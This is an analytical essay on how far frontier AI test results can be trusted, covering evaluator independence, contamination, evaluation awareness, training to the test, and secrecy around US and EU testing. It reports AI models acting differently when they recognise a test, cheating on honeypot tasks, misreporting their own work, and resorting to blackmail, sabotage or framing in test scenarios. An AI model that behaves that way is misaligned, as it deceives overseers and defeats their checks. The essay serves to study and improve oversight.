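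This objection is fair, but it combines two worries that a regulator should keep apart. An evaluator that needs a developer's goodwill may play down a danger, while one whose donors fear human extinction may exaggerate it or neglect everyday failures such as bad medical advice. The letter addresses the first worry with specific rules on ownership, business and payment, but covers shared donors only through a general duty to disclose and reduce conflicts of interest. Using evaluators with different funders would help, especially if they publish their disagreements.

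California has begun to regulate AI auditors. Governor Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026 (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations that can assess AI models and systems. AB 1405 sets up a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Illinois's SB 315 goes further on the demand for audits by requiring major frontier developers to have an independent one every year.

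A buyer can use a register to see who claims to be an auditor and what standards apply. But a developer can still choose the most lenient auditor on it, a familiar problem in financial auditing. A regulator could reduce that risk by assigning auditors, or by limiting how many years in a row a developer can use the same one. The AI Office's call raises the related idea of rotating individual evaluators.

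### Are government testers independent?

CAISSI is formally an independent division of the Commerce Department, but its staff were drawn closer to the White House in autumn 2026. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report by The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The Information cited a White House official. In November two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House didn't answer the AP's specific questions.

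Critics fear that political staff could alter or tone down findings to suit the AI industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money, which it needs. Both could happen, and the centre would struggle to resist pressure. It has had no permanent head since its last director resigned, and his predecessor lost the job within days of starting in April. It has also stopped publishing its test reports, so outsiders would be unlikely to notice if its findings were changed.

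The UK institute has trouble getting access to the models. On 24 September 2026, Politico's Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. A senior US official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems first. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute, which *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counts as one of two such cases within a month.

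The request seems to have lasted only a few weeks. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed it, though The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) notes that neither Trump's representatives nor the two companies had immediately commented. The institute's later tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, with OpenAI's safeguards off, are consistent with the Telegraph's account.

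The request could limit what the institute found out without anyone interfering with its conclusions. Politico attributed it to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which Cairncross leads, so the same official could influence both the American testers and the timing of the British tests. Timing matters because releases come so quickly. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra 22 days before its release. If the US government had started testing that same day and used the full 30 days available under its executive order, and the British had waited their turn, the institute would have received the model after the public did.

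## How far can the results be trusted?

An independent tester with full access to a model can still publish a misleading number. The questions may have been in the model's training data, or the test may measure something other than what its name suggests. A growing problem is that a model may behave well because it detects that it is being tested.

### Questions the model has already seen

Developers train models on text from the internet, which can include published test questions and their answers. This contamination inflates scores, because the model reproduces some memorised answers instead of working them out. If a model can solve 60% of new questions but has memorised the answers to a fifth of the test, it will score 68%.

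The usual check is to keep some questions private and compare scores on the public and private sets. Artificial Analysis did this for its test of factual knowledge and found almost no difference. But if the private set is small, the comparison can miss real inflation. With 200 public and 200 private questions, chance could produce a gap of nearly 10 points, enough to hide the 8-point inflation in the example. With 1,000 of each, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 4 points.

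Testers disagree about how many test questions to keep private. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canadian guidance for the international AAIMES Network of testing institutes, argues for withholding a large proportion. Otherwise, a developer can have a model write thousands of questions similar to the published ones and train on those, even if the private questions stay secret.

Private questions may also widen the gap between scores and customer satisfaction on some benchmarks. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market with six developers, 51 groups of customers and 13 benchmarks. Moving to private questions narrowed the gap on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. The paper presents this as a hypothesis to investigate, since the result depends on the simulation's design.

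### Tests that have become too easy

A test is no longer useful for comparing the best models once they all score nearly the same, which researchers call saturation. Ulurmak and Kurban describe a 2026 study that rated 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks as highly or very highly saturated. Newer tests did only slightly better, with a rate of 42.9% for benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% for those more than five years old.

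A regulator can still use a saturated capability test to establish the minimum a model can do. GPT-6 Astra's score of 100% on ExploitBench shows that the model can do what the test demands, but not how much more it can do, and no later model can score higher.

Small differences between high scores are often due to chance. In an example from the AAIMES Network guidance, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%. A model that answers 87 correctly may be no better. Comparing the two models question by question is more sensitive, but it wouldn't be enough to show that the second model is better. Even if that model got the same 83 right and four more, a split that one-sided would occur one time in eight between two equally good models.

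Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 benchmark papers, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

### Scores that measure something else

A test has construct validity if it measures what it claims to measure. This can be hard to judge from a score, as a benchmark of cheating by AI agents shows. Its tasks are honeypots, which tempt an agent with a shortcut it isn't supposed to take. The blog post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next best model.

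The tentative conclusion was that Fable 5.2 lies, overclaims and exploits weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5 does, although its benchmark score had at first looked like a large gain in honesty. Closer reading showed that Fable 5.2 had sometimes lied about its work, claiming to have used slightly different numbers from those in its code. It also cheated on an ordinary programming task that happened to have an exploitable flaw. The benchmark measured how the model responds to a recognisable kind of temptation, so a regulator who took the score as a measure of honesty would have thought Fable 5.2 three times better than it was.

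*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises testers to define what they want to measure before they choose a test, and to explain how the tasks relate to it. It also warns that automation leads testers to favour whatever a machine can easily score. In tests of honesty, for example, a program can detect a forbidden shortcut far more easily than a misleading description of someone's work.

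### Results that depend on the version and interface

Opus 4.8 usually answers the prompts that Fable's filters block, but with Fable 5 the switch depended on how the tester reached the model. Anthropic's coding tool switched automatically and recorded this only in a separate log. Testers using the programming interface got a refusal and could either retry with Opus 4.8 or count the task as a failure. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that evaluators scored blocked prompts in different ways.

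The choice can change a score considerably. Suppose the filters flag 20 of 200 tasks, Fable 5 solves 160 of the other 180, and Opus 4.8 would solve 10 of the 20 flagged tasks.

| How the tester treats flagged tasks | Score |
|---|---|
| Counts them as failures | 80% |
| Lets Opus 4.8 answer | 85% |
| Leaves them out | 89% |

All three scores are legitimate, but they measure different things. The second measures the performance a customer with the fallback gets, and the third measures Fable 5's performance on the tasks its filters allow.

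Safety results may also not reflect how the deployed product behaves. In its September 2026 system card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic reports that the model refused malicious requests in agent tests less often than any other model it evaluated. Anthropic ran those tests without the extra safeguards it uses in production, so the finding is a warning about the model but doesn't measure the product's refusal rate.

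### When testers don't get the best out of a model

Weak elicitation is easiest to see when researchers measure the same ability with different prompts. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) did this in *EvalDetectBench*, a study of how well models can tell a test from real use. They showed each model a transcript and asked it several questions, such as whether the exchange probably came from a benchmark.

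An earlier team had picked five questions that suited GPT-4.1 and used them for every model. Li and colleagues instead used a fifth of the transcripts to pick the best set of questions for each model. Each model's score was the probability that it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The fixed questions understated scores by up to 0.08, which is a large error because the best and worst of the 12 models differed by only 0.13.

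### How often models recognise a test

Li and colleagues used 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. Scores ranged from 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). Within each family of closed models, the newest model scored highest.

These scores measure whether a model can recognise a test when asked. The researchers treat them as an upper limit, since a model that can't tell when asked is unlikely to notice unprompted, but this assumes that the model answers honestly. A study that mixes transcripts from different models can also rank the models wrongly, because every model the researchers compared rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use.

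Testers can also count how often a model mentions in its reasoning that it might be in a test. Li and colleagues report that Anthropic found this rate rose from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. But Anthropic's study of Mythos Preview showed that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

The most recent figures come from examining models' internals. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes them from the November system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of Mythos 5.2's behavioural audit transcripts, Anthropic's tools linked the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

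Researchers disagree about how much this awareness changes behaviour. In its card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic says the model's internals can largely distinguish tests from real use, but the effects on behaviour have so far been modest. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested, and another which found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

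Newer models may react more strongly to being told that they are being tested. In one honeypot, peralice added a line to the prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of taking the shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work in a single environment, and telling a model about a test isn't the same as the model working it out for itself. Still, the two versions came out about ten weeks apart, so regulators shouldn't assume that a reassuring finding about one model holds for its successor.

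### Why a clean result loses more than a bad one

Suppose a regulator thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A safe model never fails the audit, and an unsafe one fails 95% of the time if it doesn't recognise the test. A clean result then reduces the chance that the model is unsafe from 50% to about 5%.

Now suppose there is a 60% chance that an unsafe model would recognise the audit and behave well throughout. The same clean result would then leave a 38% chance that the model is unsafe. A failed audit would still show that the model is unsafe, because only an unsafe model could fail it.

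In real audits, a bad result can also mislead by overstating how often a model would misbehave in ordinary use. Li and colleagues point out that a model may misbehave because it thinks it is in a simulation, where nothing it does has consequences. Anthropic's models broke into real systems after Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation. But investigators can study the transcript of a failure and repeat the test under other conditions, whereas a clean run gives them little to investigate.

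Events can also lead a developer to revise a reassuring assessment. In its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents in cybersecurity tests.

### Can testers get round the problem?

One remedy is to make tests look more like real use, for example by replaying real conversations, but this helps only if the replay is convincing. Li and colleagues had models rewrite up to nine of the last messages in a conversation, but traces of the model that wrote the original still affected whether the result looked real.

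Testers with access to a model's internals can try to suppress its awareness that it is being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes how researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activations to make it behave during a test as it did with real users. They knew what behaviour to look for because they had trained it into the model themselves. But nobody knows in advance how a commercial model behaves when it believes it isn't being tested.

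An easier option is to run each scenario with and without signs of a test and publish both rates. If the rates differ widely, the result depends on whether the model detects a test. If they are the same, the model may have detected the test both times.

Testers can also decline to draw a conclusion. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's card for Claude Haiku 4.5, in which the company withheld full results from tests involving blackmail, attempted murder and a false accusation of financial crime. The model had often said that it was being tested, and Anthropic did not trust its behaviour to be representative. *A Calibrated Instrument* also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment for the same reason. Declining is honest, but it leaves the regulator without evidence. Developers could use such doubts as an excuse to withhold bad results, so they should publish the results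 with their doubts.

### Training to the test

A developer can improve a model's test results without making the model much safer. The Anthropic study *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) showed this with three fictional scenarios in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs on average.

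The researchers generated thousands of similar scenarios and trained the model on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in them, which reduced the misbehaviour rate only to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the model also reasoned about its ethics in the examples, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much training data. But this kind of training did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations.

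Other training material, conversations in which the model advised a user facing an ethical dilemma, worked better. Three million tokens of these conversations produced the same improvement on the original test as the largest set of test-like scenarios, which had 85 million tokens. This time the model also did better in a broader audit. The result suggests that training can make a model behave better in general, but that a test resembling the training material can't show whether it has.

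Among Anthropic's released models, only Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 had any training on scenarios like these. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, yet it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5 did. These are also the two models that often said they were being tested in these scenarios. Training on similar scenarios may have helped them recognise the test, though Kutasov and colleagues don't establish this.

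If a regulator published its blackmail scenarios six months before the test, a developer acting in good faith might train on similar cases and reduce the failure rate from, say, 22% to 1%. The regulator would see a large improvement, although the model might be just as likely to misbehave in other situations. The regulator would also have lost a test that used to give a useful warning.

Regulators can still announce which behaviour they will test and what result they expect, as long as they keep the scenarios private. They should also run an audit in a different format and ask whether the developer trained on anything similar. Six days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI gave some of this information by clarifying which alignment tests it had built after training.

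If a test is kept secret, the developer can't challenge a faulty question or grader. A regulator could release old scenarios once it has replaced them, and sometimes it can safely publish the test itself. Kutasov and colleagues think training a model directly on the test cases makes sense for narrow problems, such as a particular trick for getting past a model's safeguards, because there the test case is the problem the developer needs to fix.

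### What should a report include?

Readers can look for these problems only if testers describe what they did. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard summary to accompany an evaluation. It covers who the evaluators were, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. The evaluators should also justify their methods and state their assumptions and limitations.

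The researchers scored 20 reports on leading models from 2023 to 2025, giving each item 0 for no information, 1 for a little and 2 for a full account. The average was 0.86. Reports scored fairly well on what they tested (1.25) and how (1.15), but badly on access and resources (0.35) and on how evaluators were chosen and paid (0.15). Twelve reports described the evaluators' expertise, but only three described their background. The scores measure openness rather than quality, so a report that admitted and justified having no review could get full marks for that item.

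Governments have since agreed on some of the same principles. The international network's statement dates from 12 February, according to MLex's *Global AI safety institutes share consensus and questions on AI evaluations* (2026). According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, members agree that testers should state their objectives, describe each evaluation separately, say how they elicited the model's abilities, and estimate uncertainty. Testers should also check transcripts for errors, consider different languages and cultures, and make the main findings understandable to non-specialists.

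The members left open how much testers should share. The Canadian guidance suggests that this should depend on the audience. The public should get enough to understand and assess a result, trusted bodies such as government institutes can receive more sensitive details, and developers may need the exact weaknesses to fix them. Testers should withhold dangerous material, working attacks and many of the test questions. They should always disclose conflicts of interest, the model's version and settings, and the extent to which humans checked automated grading.

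### Checking one result

The 43% result for Mythos 5.2 is worth checking because it affects how far the rest of Anthropic's behavioural audit can be trusted. The table applies the main items from the three lists to this result as cheema presents it.

| What a reader needs | What the result provides | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | How often awareness of a test shapes a substantive choice | Clear |
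| Method | Tools examine the model's internals, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10; a score of 6 or more counts | Clear in outline, though cheema finds the wording confusing and the results incomplete |
| Model and settings | Mythos 5.2, in Anthropic's automated audit | Less certain for Fable 5.2, which has extra filters |
| Elicitation | Tools that read internal activity | A better tool might find more cases |
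| Comparison | Three earlier models, at 32% to 36% | Useful if the tools and scenarios were the same |
| Uncertainty | A percentage for each model | Readers also need the number of transcripts |
| Checks on grading | A judge model gives the scores | Readers need to know how well it agrees with humans |
| Limitations | Anthropic acknowledges that awareness affects its confidence | Little or no estimate of the effect on behaviour, according to cheema |
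| Independence and access | Anthropic tested its own model, using its internals | A conflict of interest, and outsiders can't repeat the test without similar access |

The conflict of interest is less worrying than usual, because a high figure casts doubt on Anthropic's own safety tests. The number of transcripts matters more. The rise from 36% to 43% is probably real if Anthropic scored 1,000 transcripts for each model, but it could easily be due to chance if it scored only 100. The Canadian guidance gives no reason for secrecy that would justify withholding that number.

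The most serious gap in the evidence is the effect of test awareness on behaviour. A regulator could ask Anthropic how often Mythos 5.2 misbehaved in the 43% of transcripts and in the rest. If the rates were 1% and 5%, the overall rate would be about 3%, and the 5% figure might be a better guide to real use. But the model may find the most extreme scenarios easiest to recognise as tests, so the two groups of transcripts could differ in other ways. The regulator should also ask Anthropic to rerun the same scenarios with the model's awareness suppressed, and to publish both rates.

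## What is kept from the public, and on what grounds?

Leading developers became less open in 2025, by one established measure. In 2026 the US government withheld test results and the rules of its new testing scheme. Some of this secrecy is justified, because a full test report can contain working attacks or private conversations. But those risks seldom justify withholding results, such as how often a model failed, or basic facts, such as the number of transcripts behind Anthropic's 43% figure.

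### How much do developers publish?

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores 13 companies on what they disclose, using 100 indicators that each cover one kind of disclosure. Of these, 34 concern the resources that go into a model, 30 concern the model itself and 36 concern its use after release. Seven companies supplied reports on their practices. The researchers searched for information on the other six, including Anthropic, Mistral and xAI.

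The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers want to avoid a very low ranking but have little incentive to be highly transparent.

The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, and some of the fall in 2025 comes from changes to the index. The project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), explains that the researchers made several indicators harder to satisfy and scored four companies for the first time. The published figures imply that the other nine companies averaged about 49, so the addition of these four accounts for roughly half of the fall.

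Some companies did disclose less. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs published how much computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. Meta was among the companies that supplied a report, but its score still fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

Only about a quarter of the indicators concern behavioural evidence, so the detailed findings are more useful to a regulator than the total score. Developers tend to publish many test results, but often with too little detail for outsiders to reproduce them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. Usage data was among the topics companies disclosed least about.

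Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* compares seven leading models on shared benchmarks. Almost all developers reported scores on tests of general ability, such as mathematics and coding. On nine tests of safety, fairness and related qualities, most scores were missing, and only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two.

The other developers may still have tested for safety, since they run their own tests, which this count leaves out. But readers can't easily compare models when each developer uses a different test. The models in this comparison, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, are older than GPT-6 Astra, whose system card gives many results in detail.

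### From developer to regulator to public

Suppose a model completes a simulated attack on a hospital's network in 6 of 10 attempts, and its developer considers the result relevant to a catastrophic risk.

In the EU, a developer that has signed the Code of Practice puts the result in its Model Report, which the AI Office receives without redactions, except any that national security law requires. A US developer might therefore have to leave out what it learned from a classified American test.

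Article 78 of the AI Act requires officials and anyone else who helps apply the Act to protect trade secrets, source code and other confidential business information. The Commission can share this information with regulators outside the EU if it has a suitable confidentiality agreement with them.

The developer writes the public version itself, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. It may remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The Code requires only a high-level description of the results, so "6 of 10" could become "substantial ability in simulated network attacks". The Code doesn't require the developer to mark what it removed.

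A journalist could request the full report under the EU's rules on access to documents. The Commission can refuse in order to protect commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

Under California's SB 53, a large developer publishes a summary of its risk assessment itself. It may redact what is necessary to protect its trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information, and must keep the unredacted text for five years.

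Californian readers can therefore at least see that something is missing. But SB 53 doesn't require the developer to send the unredacted document to the state, so the attorney general would probably have to open an investigation to obtain it. The state does receive summaries of internal-use risk, but these are exempt from public-records requests.

EU officials are therefore better able to judge whether a redaction was fair than Californian officials, who may have nothing to compare the published version with. However, confidentiality rules limit what EU officials can say about the redaction.

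### Are the grounds for secrecy good enough?

Developers and governments have six main reasons to withhold evidence. Each protects some details, but usually leaves a good deal that they could publish.

| Ground | What should stay private | What could still be published |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Weights, training methods, unusual prompts and tools | Scores, failure rates and test conditions |
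| Help for attackers | Working attacks, unrepaired weaknesses, dangerous biological details | Success rates, and the effort needed to get past a safeguard |
| Value of test questions | Questions and answers still in use | Results, number and type of questions, retired examples |
| Users' privacy | Conversations, identifying details, very small counts | Totals, trends and the error rates of detectors |
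| Fear of liability | Legal advice | Test results and known failures |
| National security | Classified tasks and intelligence about threats | The rules of a testing scheme, and broad results |

**Trade secrets.** The trade-secret argument is weaker when a competitor could find out the same thing by buying access to the product. Artificial Analysis can measure a released model's hallucination rate without the developer's help, so withholding that rate mainly protects the developer's reputation. The case for secrecy is stronger before release, when rivals might learn from a score that a new training method works. IBM's transparency score of 95 suggests that companies can disclose far more than most do. But IBM sells mainly to businesses, and Wan and colleagues found that companies with such customers were consistently more open. A consumer chatbot company may gain less from the same openness.

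One reason for withholding evidence is that it could help attackers. Publishing a method for disabling a safeguard would be dangerous, but a success rate contains no instructions. OpenAI, for example, told the public that GPT-6 Astra had broken into a browser but did not publish the attack. Even without the method, a result can help criminals choose a product if it shows that one company's safeguards are much weaker than another's. That may justify a delay while the developer repairs the weakness, but it is a poor reason to withhold the result permanently, because customers also need to know which product is weaker.

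Keeping test questions secret stops developers from training on the answers, but it also makes results harder to reproduce. The transparency index gives credit to developers that release the code and prompts needed to repeat their tests, while the Canadian guidance for testing institutes recommends withholding many questions. A developer that followed this advice could lose points on the index for a sensible precaution. Secrecy wouldn't justify leaving out the overlap between training data and test questions, though, because the developer can report it as a percentage without revealing the questions.

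Companies withhold chat transcripts to protect users' privacy. People tell chatbots about their illnesses and crimes, and even anonymous transcripts can identify them. But OpenAI could publish the error rates behind its estimate that 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning, and Anthropic could break down its account bans by reason, without exposing anyone. Very small counts need more care. If a company reports that one person at a named laboratory asked about a particular virus, that person's colleagues may work out who it was.

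A developer may withhold evidence because it fears liability. If it publishes evidence that its model sometimes invents drug doses, an injured patient's lawyer can use the document to show that the developer knew. This fear is not among SB 53's grounds for redaction, but it can still influence what a developer tests and writes down. Secrecy may not protect the developer for long, since a court can order it to hand over relevant records. Lawmakers could require the tests and limit penalties for developers that promptly publish and fix the problems they find, but they would need to preserve injured people's right to compensation.

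**National security.** Government testers may build tasks around unpatched software flaws or intelligence about a hostile state's plans, and publishing those tasks could do serious damage. Results are often less sensitive. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, published GPT-6.2 Astra's success against Zero Energy. The US government has withheld much more.

### The American testing framework

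Executive Order 14409 provides for a classified benchmark and lets the director of the National Security Agency, the US electronic intelligence agency, decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers, according to the letter in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), from Senator Ted Budd's office.

The order also called for a voluntary framework for working with developers. On 3 August the White House said the framework was complete, but would not say what it contained or who had seen it (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The next day, officials went through it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026).

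Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cites three sources saying that only participating companies would get the details of the framework. It was expected to set the rules for the government's access to unreleased models, including how confidentiality and intellectual property would be protected. It was unclear which "trusted partners" would get early access to the models, or whether they would include foreign governments. The order doesn't require the government to publish the framework. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework still had not been released.

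The security argument is much weaker for the framework than for the test questions. An attacker learns very little from knowing that a company must provide a model by a certain date. The EU has published its rules on how officials may examine a model, including their right to request its weights. If parts of the American framework describe how the government protects model weights, officials could redact those parts and release the rest.

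Secrecy may also help the companies that have read the document. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, Nolan (2026) reports that smaller developers have complained and that critics fear Washington is quietly deciding who gets a head start. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, adds that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview and that a coalition from the left and right wants the framework published. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that outsiders won't know which companies the framework covers or what criteria the government will use.

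Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued for the framework on 1 September under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to many federal records. It also sought the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the framework. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the government is now choosing which companies can release their products. The White House describes the framework as voluntary. Outsiders can't tell which description is more accurate without reading the rules.

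The lawsuit produced 132 pages of records within two weeks, but the AI critic Gary Marcus wrote that they revealed the framework only "very partly" (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026). The administration later declined to produce key documents despite its September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

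### The testing centre's missing reports

The federal testing centre, now called CAISSI, had begun to say less even before the order. On 5 May it announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would let it test models before release. The notice was removed from its website a few days later at the White House's request, according to a CNN report carried by the local broadcaster KQ2.

On 9 June The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* notes that the Journal relied on unnamed sources. A CNN story carried by another local broadcaster, KEYT, also cited unnamed sources and described wider restrictions that barred even meetings with other agencies.

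Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, asked the White House on 30 June to let the centre publish its research where possible. He pointed out that its earlier reports on weaknesses in DeepSeek's models had helped businesses avoid unsafe products. A confidential report to the White House would not have warned those businesses.

The pause had at least one exception. On 23 July the centre and the UK's AI Security Institute published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026) compares the model's success rate on ExploitBench with those of other models and gives 95% confidence intervals. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the centre's parent agency.) Both governments evidently considered it safe to publish a model's cyber scores. They might have good reasons to withhold comparable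 scores for an American model before its release, but the case for doing so is much weaker once the model is on sale.

### Is it enough to inform the regulator?

Some people would argue that developers need to show the evidence only to officials. Unlike members of the public, a regulator can read the whole report, including attacks and business plans that nobody should publish, and can order changes if it finds a danger.

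Developers may also be more candid in private. A developer would probably write a much vaguer account of how its safety argument might fail if competitors and lawyers could read the Model Report. Publishing everything could therefore leave the regulator with worse evidence, which is a good argument for confidential reports.

But it assumes that the regulator has the power, staff and independence to act on what it reads. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the American centre has continued to test frontier models, though neither the federal government nor the companies have a legal duty to heed its findings. The centre has about 30 staff, according to the CNN report on KEYT's site. If such a body finds a serious problem and nobody acts, publishing the finding may be the only way left to press for action.

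The AI Office has much stronger powers, so the argument for confidentiality is more persuasive there. But its officials can still overlook a mistake, and outsiders who have seen none of the evidence would struggle to notice it. Hospitals and foreign governments also can't rely on findings that are withheld from them.

These replies justify publishing results and the rules for testing. They don't require a developer to publish a working attack or its plans for the next model. Regulators can therefore use graded disclosure, in which different audiences receive different amounts of detail. For the simulated hospital attack, it might look like this:

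- **The public** would learn the model's version, the result of 6 in 10 with its plausible range of about 30% to 90%, and whether the safeguards were on. The report would also say what kinds of information were missing and why.
- **Vetted researchers and partner governments** would receive a description of the network and transcripts without the attack code. They could check whether the scoring was fair and whether a faulty tool had affected the result.
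- **The regulator** would receive everything, including the attack code and the test environment.

The AI Office could compare the public summary with the full Model Report and state whether the summary was fair, without revealing any secrets. California could do the same only if it first required developers to send it the unredacted text. Both could also set a date for reviewing each redaction, since the details of a software flaw may no longer need to be secret once users have installed the fix, and a test question loses its value once testers stop using it.

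Graded disclosure would still depend on who decides which researchers to trust. If the developer chooses them, it can leave out its critics. A regulator could choose them instead, but a government that wants to hide its own test results would be tempted to do the same.

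## How do outside researchers gather evidence on their own?

Researchers without special access from a developer or government can still question a public chatbot, collect what it posts, or download an open-weight model. In 2026, outside researchers used such methods to measure how often chatbots misinformed American voters and to estimate how many sexualised images xAI's chatbot Grok had posted on the social network X. These researchers can record what a product does, but they usually have to guess how often ordinary users encounter the same behaviour.

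### What outsiders can do without permission

The simplest method is to send a product a fixed list of questions and check the answers. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) sent Google 55,393 trending queries over 40 days to study AI Overviews, the AI-written answers in its search results. Because researchers control the wording, they can compare products fairly or track changes in one product. But the error rate depends on which questions are on the list. Hussain (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, tested ChatGPT with 110 prompts and warns that rates from any such set apply only to that set, not to the model in general.

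A researcher can also pose as a particular kind of user. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* lists location, language, subscription and earlier conversations as things that can affect a chatbot's answer. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) describes how NPR posed as a liberal, an independent and a conservative voter in New York. All five chatbots at first declined to recommend candidates. After two or three prompts, four gave lists of candidates to the liberal and the conservative, but none gave one to the independent.

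NPR would have had to repeat each conversation many times to establish that the voter's politics caused the difference, because a chatbot may answer the same prompt differently the next time. Even then, NPR wouldn't know how many real voters keep pushing after a refusal.

Donated conversations come closer to real use. For WildChat, researchers gave people free access to a chatbot in return for permission to publish what they typed. Evertune's *What AI models are saying to voters ahead of the midterms* draws on a commercial panel of more than 150 million conversations and reports roughly 40,000 prompts a week about the midterms in August. But people who agree to share their chats may differ from those who refuse, and they may keep back conversations about crimes or illnesses. Developers don't have this problem with their own logs. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) uses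 such logs and reports that about 10% of US conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics on Election Day.

When a chatbot posts in public, outside researchers can count what it produces for real users. Few chatbots do this. The method worked for Grok on X but would reveal almost nothing about ChatGPT.

Open-weight models allow the most thorough tests. A researcher who downloads one can remove its safeguards and examine its internals. They can also repeat a test years later, because the developer cannot change or withdraw their copy. The results may not apply to a company's hosted version of the same model, which can have its own filters and instructions. The largest models also need hardware that few universities can spare.

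### Seven chatbots and the midterms

Innovating for the Public Good, a non-profit, commissioned the political consultancy Dewey Square Group to test seven products before the November 2026 elections: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, and Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode. The researchers asked about 63 close races, copying their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions to avoid inventing questions that nobody asks. The results, which Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026) published in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, cover 151,872 answers.

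In a sample of October's answers, 13.9% of those about how, when and where to vote contained an outdated or inaccurate fact, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. About a third of Claude's answers to these questions were inaccurate or out of date, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. If all seven products supplied equal numbers of answers, the other four averaged about 7%.

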